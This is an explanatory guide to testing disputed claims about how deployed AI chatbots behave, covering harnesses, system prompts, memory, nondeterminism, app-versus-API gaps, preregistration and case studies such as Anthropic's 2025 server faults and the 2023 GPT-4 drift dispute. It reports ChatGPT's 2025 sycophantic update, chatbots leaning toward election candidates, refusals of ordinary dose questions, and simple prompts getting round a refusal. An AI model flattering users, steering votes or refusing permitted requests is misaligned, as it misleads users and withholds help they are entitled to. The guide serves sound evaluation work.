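# How to test disputed claims about what deployed AI models do

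## What people dispute, and what they are observing

People who use AI models often disagree about how those models behave, and many of the disagreements are about facts that can be checked. In the spring of 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the trouble to three changes in the software around the model. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio, asked two models to name a candidate in nearly 500 American election races. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. In April 2025, OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, was praising almost any idea users typed in (VentureBeat, 2025), until OpenAI withdrew an update that it conceded, in *Sycophancy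 in GPT‑4o*, was "overly flattering or agreeable".

All of these people were looking at answers on a screen. Those answers came from a deployed system, which consists of a language model together with hidden instructions, settings, surrounding software and servers. People usually blame the model, which is a very large set of numbers fixed by training. A computer uses those numbers to work out, from the text so far, how probable each possible next word is. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* points out that the model stays the same unless people change it. The provider can change most of the other parts of the system without touching the model.

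### From the question to the answer

Suppose that a voter opens ChatGPT before the 2026 midterm elections and types "Who should I vote for in the Senate race in Texas?"

The app passes the sentence to a harness, the software that gives the model tools such as web search, manages its memory of the session and supplies its instructions. These tools can change the answer. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, ran a sample of 30 races with web search switched off. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that Grok then made no choice in 27 of them and named Democrats in the other three, while GPT still named the Democrat in 24. The sample is small, but the results fit Parikh's view that Grok's lean came largely from what it searched for and found, and GPT's from the model itself. Search may also help explain why Grok appeared to lean the other way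 in a Washington Post test. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in that test the earlier Grok 4.3 gave exclusively left-leaning arguments more often than exclusively right-leaning ones. The questions and the version differed too, so nobody can attribute the reversal to search alone.

The harness places a system prompt before the voter's sentence. This prompt contains instructions from the provider or from a developer building on the model, and the user often cannot see it. Requests sent through the API, the interface software uses to reach a model, can also include hidden text. In Convovo's study, every API request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers could neither read nor remove. Changing the system prompt is quick. When OpenAI wanted to reduce the flattery in April 2025, it edited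 the system prompt late on a Sunday night and did not begin to bring back the older model until Monday.

Many chatbots also store details from a user's past conversations and draw on them in new ones, so two people who type the same words may not be sending the same request. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had 167 people put the same election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Their preliminary analysis, *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026), found that answers with and without memory differed in political slant by 0.16 standard deviations more than two answers in the same setting did. The effect was small but statistically clear. The evidence that memory shifted answers towards each user's own party was weaker and fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

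The provider's software also selects the model, and the name in the menu doesn't reliably show which one. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that by May 2025 it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name. Users can also see new behaviour when no model has changed, because the provider has moved their account from one version to another.

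An effort setting controls how much reasoning the model produces before it answers. More reasoning usually gives better answers but takes longer, so the provider has to pick a default, and changing that default changes the product for everyone who leaves the setting alone. Lowering the default was one of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints.

The request then reaches a server, and servers differ. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip. In August 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing fault began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Because the routing tended to keep a user on the same server, some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. A separate fault could put Thai or Chinese characters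 into replies to English questions. Anthropic attributed these problems to its infrastructure.

In the last step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely words. Answers to the same question can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely word and should therefore give the same answer every time. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers.

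Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces these differences to rounding and to how busy the server is. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of addition. When two candidate words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. With software that removed the dependence on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports similar divergence when the number or version of the graphics chips changes,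 especially in models that reason at length before answering.

At higher temperatures, a model usually gives different outputs when the same prompt is repeated. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats of a prompt to GPT-4o mini, a small model, gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs at temperature 0 and in almost every run at 0.7. Many of those differences are only in wording, but some change the substance.

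Temperature 0 is not always the right setting for a test. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, temperature 0 produces "yes" nearly every time, so the tester records a near-certainty that ordinary users don't see. *GYROval* relays a similar caution that lowering the temperature can bias the estimate.

A single answer is one draw from a distribution of possible answers, and claims about a model's behaviour are about that distribution. After the midterms, Princeton CITP found that ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%) to questions about whom the user should have voted for. If every such answer carries the same 5.5% chance, someone who asks once will probably see no recommendation. Someone who asks ten times has a 43% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.945¹⁰), and reaching a 95% chance takes 53 attempts. So two users can post contradictory screenshots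 of the same system without either having faked anything.

### Capability and behaviour

Capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions, and behaviour is what a deployed system does in response to given inputs. Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* explains that a model with a capability may or may not display it in response to a particular prompt.

The voting question shows the difference between what a model can do and what it does for a given user. When Convovo's researchers put the question directly to the ChatGPT app, it declined to recommend anyone. Parikh said that simple prompts got round the refusal and produced recommendations that largely matched those from the API. The model could therefore pick a candidate all along, but whether a user saw it do so depended on the wording and on whether they used the app or the API. It can also depend on the date. Princeton's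 researchers found an explicit recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers before the election, compared with 34 of 616 afterwards. It is very unlikely that ChatGPT had learned in the meantime how to match a candidate to a voter's priorities.

The distinction between capability and behaviour affects what counts as evidence. One success under fair conditions is strong evidence of a capability, but one failure is only weak evidence against it, since a different prompt or setting might have worked. A claim about behaviour needs a rate, measured under the conditions users have. People easily confuse the two. In 2023, GPT-4's score on a set of prime-number questions fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Normal Tech attributed the drop, which looked like a lost ability, to a change in the model's habitual guess. The difference may not matter to a user whose prompt has stopped working, even if another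 prompt would still work.

### How much the harness matters

The clearest current example of how the software around a model, its harness, can affect its performance comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. On the same day in September 2026, the benchmark's makers published scores for OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the full results.

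| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (compaction). OpenAI had described the effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Retained reasoning and compaction together raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI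 has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but the September figures come from ARC Prize and show the same effect.

Effort makes a large difference in the Standard column of the table and hardly any in the other, so whether more reasoning helps depends on the harness.

Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it. People go wrong when they compare a score from one setup with a score from the other. For example, Astra's 99.9% spread widely next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that TNW had printed the comparison itself.

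### Controlled tests and field measurement

Evidence about deployed systems comes from controlled tests and field measurement. In a controlled test, the tester chooses the inputs and changes one thing at a time. Field measurement records what a system does in real use, with inputs the measurer did not write.

A controlled test is a much better way to find a cause. Princeton's memory comparison works because the same person asks the same question with only one setting changed. The comparison of answers before and after the election is weaker because the vote had taken place and the researchers had also changed their questions to the past tense. They say they cannot tell which change made ChatGPT more likely to name candidates.

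But a controlled test covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask. OpenAI's offline evaluations of the flattering update, which are tests on prepared questions, generally looked good before release, but none of the evaluations it required before launch tracked flattery. Within about two days of the full release, the problem was plain from real use. Convovo's study raises a related difficulty because its prompt ordered the model to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI objected, in a statement quoted by IBTimes UK, that this does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The objection is fair as a point about how often users receive such recommendations, but it does not answer Parikh's further claim that the same leanings will appear in more general political conversations. Checking that claim would require a test with more ordinary questions, or records of real ones.

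Field measurement can show how common a topic is in real use. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* finds that politics and public record ranks 66th of 189 topics in American conversations with Claude, level with home furnishing. A set of test questions could not have produced that figure, and could not easily reveal a fault that appears only in long sessions of a kind the tester never imagined.

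Causes are harder to identify after deployment, because the users, their questions and the system may all change in the same week. Developers partly solve this with A/B tests, in which some users receive the new version and the rest keep the old one, but they still have to choose what to measure. OpenAI ran such a test on the flattering update, looking at ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

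### Who holds the data

Users have their own logs, which can be extensive. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the tool had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Such logs can show when behaviour changed, but they contain nothing about other people's sessions and little about what the provider altered.

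Outside researchers can pay for API access and send thousands of questions under settings they choose. But they are then testing a different deployed system from the app, usually one without the app's system prompt or the user's stored memory. To test ChatGPT as people use it, the Princeton team had to recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that sent the questions from their accounts.

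Only the developer has the traffic from all users and the history of changes to models, prompts and servers, but this advantage has limits. Anthropic's privacy controls limit when its engineers may look at conversations, particularly those that users have not reported, and in 2025 this kept them from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them to a routine change that day in how the company spread requests across servers. Outsiders had even less information in the flattery case. OpenAI had expected the April 2025 update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and by its own account it gave too little detail in the release notes about what had changed.

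## Stating the claim so that evidence could count against it

The complaint that a chatbot "refuses everything now" is hard to test because almost any result is compatible with it. If someone shows that the chatbot answered a question, the person complaining can reply that they meant other questions, or that it was worse last week. They may well have noticed something real, but a test can settle it only once they have said which results would show them to be wrong.

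### Rewriting a complaint as a claim

A testable claim specifies the system and its version, the kind of input, the observable behaviour, the comparison, the size of the effect and the period. Suppose a nurse posts the complaint above about the chatbot app on her phone, and a colleague who has noticed nothing offers to help her test it.

They first specify the system. She uses the app with its default model and settings and keeps memory off, so the claim is about the app, and sending questions through the API would test something else. She notes the model's name and any version number the app displays.

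The nurse's word "everything" is too broad. Her history shows that the app still drafts her emails and explains her payslip, and that it refused only when she asked about doses of common medicines. What she says about herself could also affect the answers. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical information that models withhold, compared the answers given to laypeople and to physicians and found a significant difference in three of five models. The nurse never mentions her job in her questions, so the claim should include that detail.

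"Refuses" could mean several things, so the two of them need a definition that strangers would apply in the same way, such as "the answer states no dose or range of doses". Under this rule, a friendly paragraph that sends her to a pharmacist counts as a refusal, but a dose surrounded by warnings does not. Other people might define refusal differently, and some disputes are only about the definition.

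"Now" implies a comparison with an earlier time. Her impression is that the trouble began in September, so they compare the first two weeks of August with the first two weeks of October. She thinks refusals went from almost none to about a third. She doesn't have to guess the exact figure, but she does have to name the smallest rise that would bear out her complaint, and she settles on 20 percentage points. The full claim is then:

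> The share of the phone app's answers that state no dose was at least 20 percentage points higher on 1–14 October 2026 than on 1–14 August. This claim covers questions about adult doses of common medicines from users who do not mention their job, asked with the default model and settings and memory off.

The August version of the app is no longer available, but the nurse can put every dose question from her August chats to the app again in October and compare the answers. Testing the August version itself would be better. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) recommends that firms keep dated versions of their models, so that people can judge a contested output on the model that produced it. For a chatbot app, the firm would also have to keep the system prompt and settings from that date.

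The new claim is much narrower than the complaint, and test results could show that it is false. If the app gave no dose in 6% of answers in August and 9% in October, and the test was large enough to detect a rise of 20 points, the nurse was wrong about dose questions. If the rise was 25 points, she was right about them, but "everything" was still an exaggeration. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting tests of AI systems, asks testers to state exactly what they measured and which claim it is meant to support. Stating both together makes it harder to test dose questions and then announce a result about refusals in general.

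### Five kinds of claim

People arguing about what an AI model does often start with one kind of claim and end up defending another. For example, a screenshot shows that an app refused a request once. The caption says that it refuses all the time, and the replies add that this started last month, that a rival's app never does it, and that the company is afraid of lawsuits. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

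| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The app sometimes gives no dose | One complete, authentic case | Proof that the case is a fake, or that the user had told the app to leave out doses |
| It gives no dose in 30% of answers | A count over questions that the tester picked without knowing the answers | A clearly different rate in a count of that kind |
| The rate has risen since August | The same questions, scored in the same way, with a bigger difference between dates than between two runs on one date | No such difference, in a test large enough to detect the claimed rise |
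| This app does it more than a rival's | The same questions put to both under comparable conditions | Equal rates, or an order that reverses when the tester rewords the questions |
| A new system prompt causes it | Changing only the system prompt changes the rate | The refusals continue under the old prompt, or began before the new one |

One reproduced case proves that something happens but is almost no evidence of how often. When millions of people use a service, some of them will take screenshots of very rare behaviour every day. Sometimes a single case is enough, for example to refute a company's statement that its product never does something.

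Failing to reproduce a behaviour is only weak evidence against a claim unless the conditions match. During Anthropic's routing fault, for example, users whose requests went to unaffected servers could have tried the same prompts repeatedly without learning whether the complaints were true. A test under matching conditions also needs enough tries, because thirty without a refusal are still compatible with a refusal rate of nearly 10%.

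A claim that a model has changed needs to allow for the normal variation between its answers to the same question. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured this variation in a later version of their paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They put questions from American opinion polls to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and found that 27% of its opinions had changed. When they ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so random variation accounts for only a small part of the 27%.

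Claims about causes are the hardest to establish, and timing alone is weak evidence for them. People also tend to add a motive, such as saving money. A product's answers can show that it got worse, but evidence that the company intended this would have to come from documents or from people involved.

### What makes a user's report usable

Most of these disputes begin with reports from users, and many reports consist of a screenshot and a complaint. A report is much more useful when it includes the full conversation, the settings, the date, the number of attempts and an explanation of how the user chose the case. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a form on which researchers would record similar details: the exact model version, the date of access, every prompt word for word, the rules for retrying and handling refusals, and the number of prompts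 they tried beforehand.

Everything earlier in a conversation is part of the model's input, so a screenshot of the last exchange may leave out the cause of the behaviour. Twenty messages earlier, for example, the user may have asked for short answers without numbers. The report should also include any standing instructions the user has saved in the app, because they are part of the input too. A user who removes private details should rerun the edited conversation to check that it still produces the behaviour.

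How strong a case is as evidence depends on the number of attempts. "It refused" could describe a user's only attempt or the one refusal in twenty, and a reader can't tell which unless the user says so.

People most often leave out how they selected their cases. If the nurse posts her five worst conversations, readers learn that refusals happen and what they look like, and the developer gets something to investigate. If she instead writes that she asked 40 dose questions between 1 and 14 October, that 13 got no dose and that all 40 are attached, readers also learn the rate for her use of the app, but not for other people's. Hundreds of reports from a forum don't reveal that wider rate either, because users who have had no trouble rarely post.

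### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

By July 2023, many enthusiasts had concluded from their own use that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse. A widely read post claimed that OpenAI had degraded it to save computing costs, which the company denied. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws now that the novelty had worn off. He thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

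On 18 July, Chen and colleagues published the first version of their paper. They had given the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered through its API. One task was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, thinking step by step. Between the two versions, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Another task was to solve 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a site that runs submitted code against tests. The share of GPT-4's answers that LeetCode accepted fell from 52% to 10%. In headlines, journalists asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

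Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out in a reply on Normal Tech that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a program can score 100% by always answering "yes" or 0% by always answering "no", without testing whether any number is prime. They then tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had moved in the opposite direction. In one transcript, GPT-4 listed the divisors it would have to check, then said that none of them divided the number, without doing any division.

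They objected to how the programming result was scored. The prompt asked for code only. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which make a chat window display it in a box, and LeetCode rejected the whole answer. The researchers had counted this as a failure without checking whether the code inside was correct.

Chen and colleagues revised the paper, which appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* (Price, 2024, *Journal Article*). The revision added 500 composite numbers to the test, rescored the code without the formatting marks and included several new tasks.

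| Test | Version of the paper | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only | First | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites | Revised | 84% | 51% |
| Code accepted as delivered | Both | 52% | 10% |
| Code accepted without formatting marks | Revised | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered | Revised | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The results did not support the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at writing code. With the formatting marks around the code removed, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems and the March version solved 26. Fifty problems are too few to show that it had improved much.

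The result on primes is less clear-cut. On a test that is half primes and half composites, a model that almost always answers "no" scores about 50%, so the June version's 51% fits Normal Tech's account. The March version's 84% fits less well. If that version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must also have rejected about 70% of the composites, so it was not simply answering "yes". This is probably because the two sets of composites differed in difficulty. The revised paper's set included even numbers, which make up more than half of all composites of this size and which anyone can spot from the last digit. Normal Tech had deliberately excluded them. The June version therefore did worse on a mixed set, but neither test shows that GPT-4 could ever check a difficult number or that it had lost that skill.

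Later tests supported the claim that GPT-4's behaviour had changed. Normal Tech reproduced the finding that the June version ignored the instruction to think step by step and answered only yes or no. The average answer to a question about whether a number was prime fell from 821 characters in March to 4 in June. The revised paper reported the same change on another task, counting "happy numbers", which are defined by a rule about the squares of their digits. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised its accuracy on this task by 56.6 percentage points in March but by only 3.2 in June. Without that request, its accuracy rose slightly between March and June, from 27% to 32%.

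GPT-4 had also become much less willing to give opinions, as the last row of the table shows. A user who complained in June that it now refused almost everything would have been nearly right about opinion questions. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions, 5% instead of 21%, but the researchers had chosen these 100 questions because a model is not supposed to answer them directly, so the drop is not evidence of whether it refused ordinary requests.

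The revised paper also has a scoring problem. In one new test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets, and its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version did use the brackets, but it capitalized the first letter of the word. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the user, because a program that expects lower case would break, while a human reader would hardly notice.

The test did not cover several of the things people were arguing about in July. The researchers compared two dated versions in the API, so they could not say what had happened inside the ChatGPT app. They also had no evidence that OpenAI had degraded the model on purpose, and Matei Zaharia, one of the three researchers, confirmed that they were not suggesting it. His co-author James Zou told Scientific American it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.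 OpenAI wrote on 20 July that most of its metrics had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

### What the two sides should agree before testing

Normal Tech found the faults in the test after the headlines appeared. A sceptic who had seen the questions and the scoring rule beforehand would probably have asked why no composite numbers were included and how correct code with extra formatting would be scored. Other fields have two ways of making people raise such questions early.

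Researchers can preregister a study by publishing a dated statement of their hypothesis, method and analysis before they collect any data. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that venues for AI research do not require this. Vaccaro shows why it would help, using a test of anchoring, the tendency to let a number seen earlier pull an estimate towards it. The test covered 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question and other reasonable choices. Depending on which combinations they reported, researchers could have concluded that language models show human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse.

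A registered plan also lets readers see when a result depends on a later decision. The plan for *IatroBench* left empty outputs out of the main test for withheld information, but the analysis counted GPT-5.2's empty outputs as omissions. The paper's table of deviations shows that under the original plan the finding holds for five of the six models but misses the usual significance threshold for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08). Anyone who tests for refusals will also have to decide whether to count blank answers. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that locks the prompts, pass criteria and scoring programs before any data exist and stops the run if the API reports a different model version from the registered one.

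Running a test on a language model costs almost nothing, so a tester can try a hundred prompts in private and then register the one that worked. Economists quoted by Vaccaro conclude that preregistration has little to offer for such tests. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, and asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried first. This disclosure depends on researchers' honesty, although lying carries some risk if they must also share their raw outputs.

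*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) offers a solution that depends less on trust. The researcher registers the whole procedure and then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried in advance. The paper tested this with setups that produced false findings, for example that AI had written peer reviews dating from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Seven setups produced a false finding on the previous model, and six of them failed to do so on the next one. The method suits claims about models in general. It can't settle a dispute about a version that is already in use, but the two sides in such a dispute can hold back a set of questions that neither has run. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, also reserved part of its test.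 It specified the directions and sizes of 13 outcomes in advance and ran the reserved part once. Nine outcomes came out exactly as specified.

The other method is adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design the test together. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) traces explicit examples back to the 1980s. The University of Pennsylvania's Adversarial Collaboration Project asks both sides to describe each other's positions in terms the other side accepts as fair, agree on a test that could change their minds, and publish jointly whatever the result.

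*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) gives a detailed protocol for testing a disputed claim. A neutral arbiter records beforehand which results would change each side's mind and how each side would explain results it didn't want. The arbiter also controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other withdraws. The dispute in the paper was about when people estimate that a group contains more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, which is impossible. Both sides had predicted that a certain wording would remove the error, but in the first experiment the error persisted in one of the two stories. The two sides never agreed on how to interpret the results, but because their predictions were on record, neither could claim to have expected those results.

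People who have tried adversarial collaboration mostly speak well of it. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. The scholars reported that the projects took more work than usual at the start, caused few serious conflicts and rarely produced a clear winner. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so these results are probably too favourable.

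The nurse and her colleague can put their agreement on one page. They should list the exact prompts and their source, which is every dose question from her August chats, including those the app answered well. The scoring rule should cover blank answers, error messages and partial answers, and they should work out the score an app would get by giving the same reply every time. They should also fix the number of questions and repeats in advance, so that neither can stop when the count looks good.

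Then each writes down what would change their mind. The colleague will accept the claim if refusals rose by 20 points or more, and the nurse will withdraw it if they rose by less than 10. They agree that if the rise is in between, they will call the result inconclusive and run more questions.

They should also settle who has to show what. The nurse says the rate rose, so she has to produce the complete August conversations. If her colleague says he can't reproduce the refusals, he has to show that he used the same app, version and settings and asked often enough. If the company says nothing changed, it has to produce its record of changes to the model, the system prompt and the settings, because nobody else has one. Vaccaro makes a similar argument about researchers, who know the full history of their experiments and should disclose it, since others would otherwise have to reconstruct it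 themselves. If the company keeps its record private, the nurse and her colleague can still find out whether refusals increased, but they are much less likely to find out why.

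## Establishing which system is answering

The nurse's colleague could use a short program to send each of her dose questions through the API a hundred times. But without the app's system prompt, memory and search tool, he would be testing a different deployed system from the one on her phone, even if the model were the same.

### The app and the API

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven systems on nine benchmarks through the API and the chat interface. All seven had lower average accuracy in the chat interface, by a mean of 3.4%. For comparison, two successive OpenAI models, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant, differed by 4.5% on the same benchmarks through the API. The gap between interface and API for GPT 5.4 Thinking was larger than that. The systems also ranked differently in the chat interface. The correlation between the two rankings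 was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so API scores are a weak guide to which app does best.

Differences in behaviour can be much larger. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to disordered and conspiratorial thinking in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, which two research assistants and GPT-5 graded. ChatGPT-4o's undesirable behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app, and the app referred users to help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the app did worse. These ratios are rough, because the 56 conversations covered four combinations of model and route (app or API).

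Systems offered under the same model name can give nearly opposite answers. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score a pseudo-scientific claim, with higher scores for more acceptance. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the claim about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. Three months later, the API average was still 75, but on the web the model answered 0 in thirteen of fifteen runs. Gemini 3 Pro differed in the other direction, averaging 36 on the web and 15 through the API.

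The app is sometimes less restrained than the API, even though companies add safeguards for the public. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that seven models' answers to psychological questionnaires showed less hostility through the API than through the app. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) also found systematic differences between the two routes in how ChatGPT and Gemini moderate sensitive statements.

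The sources behind an answer also differ between the app and the API. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a comparison of product recommendations, 39.5% of ChatGPT's answers in the app drew on only one type of source, compared with 52.3% through the API. For Gemini, the shares were 32.5% and 4.2%. The Decoder describes a Hamburg study of more than 24,000 ChatGPT answers about news, in which the API relied more on encyclopedias and niche sites unless the question asked for varied sources.

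API and app results differ in a direction that depends on the model, the version and the topic, so no single correction can turn an API result into an app result. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), explanations differed more between the API and the app than between repeated runs on one of them, even when both chose the same benchmark answer.

A tester who needs the API can try to copy the app's conditions. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health answers, did this for two ChatGPT models. The researchers switched off reasoning and tools for GPT-5.3 Instant, and chose high effort and web search for GPT-5.4 Thinking. They left the system prompt empty, so the API models ran without ChatGPT's hidden instructions. In ChatGPT, every GPT-5.4 answer also began with a short preamble about how the model would approach the question, which the API answers lacked. Word counts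 for the ChatGPT answers would therefore depend on whether the preamble was included.

The API is the right place to test claims about software built on it, or about how models compare under equal conditions. For a claim about an app, a large API test is useful only alongside a smaller sample from the app that shows whether the app and API results agree.

### What to record

Readers can't judge a result or repeat the test unless they know the conditions. The completed checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) shows how specific the record can be. The researchers used an API through one gateway, OpenRouter, with version 2.15.0 of OpenAI's Python software, and sent every request as a separate conversation.

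| Condition | What to record or hold fixed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Route and account | App, website or API; direct or through a reseller; free or paid plan | Plans may include different models, and some accounts may be in an A/B test |
| Version name | The exact name, with its date if it has one | A name ending in "latest" can point to a new model tomorrow |
| System prompt | The full text, or a note that the provider hides it; any saved instructions | It is part of every request |
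| Effort setting | The level, even if it is the default | Providers change defaults |
| Tools | Which ones are on, such as web search | Search results change from day to day |
| Memory | Off, or identical stored details; a new conversation for each question | Earlier text affects later answers |
| Region | Country and language | Servers, search results and legal rules may differ |
| Time | Date, hour and time zone of each request | A fault may last a few hours |
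| Software version | The app, browser, harness or programming library | An update can change what the software sends |

It is best to hold fixed the test conditions that the tester controls. The provider controls the servers and often the system prompt, so for these the tester can only record when and how each request was sent. It helps to ask the same few questions at the start and end of a long test. If the two sets of answers differ more than answers from two runs on the same afternoon usually do, the system may have changed partway through.

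A complete record still doesn't identify the server that answered, and in 2025 that was what mattered for users of Claude.

### Anthropic's three server faults

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found these reports hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. By late August they were so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation, which uncovered three overlapping faults in its servers.

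The routing fault, which sent ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens, began on 5 August. It affected about 0.8% of requests until a routine change on 29 August made it worse, and it peaked at 16% on 31 August. It was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on 18 September.

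Anthropic caused the corruption fault on 25 August by misconfiguring servers that use Google's TPU chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, which produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters and obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The token-selection fault was the hardest to pin down. Before drawing the next token, Anthropic's software narrows the choice to the most probable candidates. On the TPU servers, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different candidates first, and the most probable one was sometimes dropped. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding an error in a fast,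 approximate method of finding the top candidates. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Even switching on debugging tools could change whether the error appeared. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and found user reports consistent with it for Opus 3. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but withdrew the new code there as well.

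Anthropic checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first, but none of this caught the faults. The company explained that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a bad token may not spoil the final answer, and that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. The faults also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random variation.

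A benchmark can miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, but only 40% on a misconfigured server. If 0.8% of requests go to that server, the score falls by 0.3 points, while chance alone can move it by a point. At 16%, the score falls by more than 6 points, which is large enough to notice, but only if the benchmark runs on the affected servers while the fault is occurring. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

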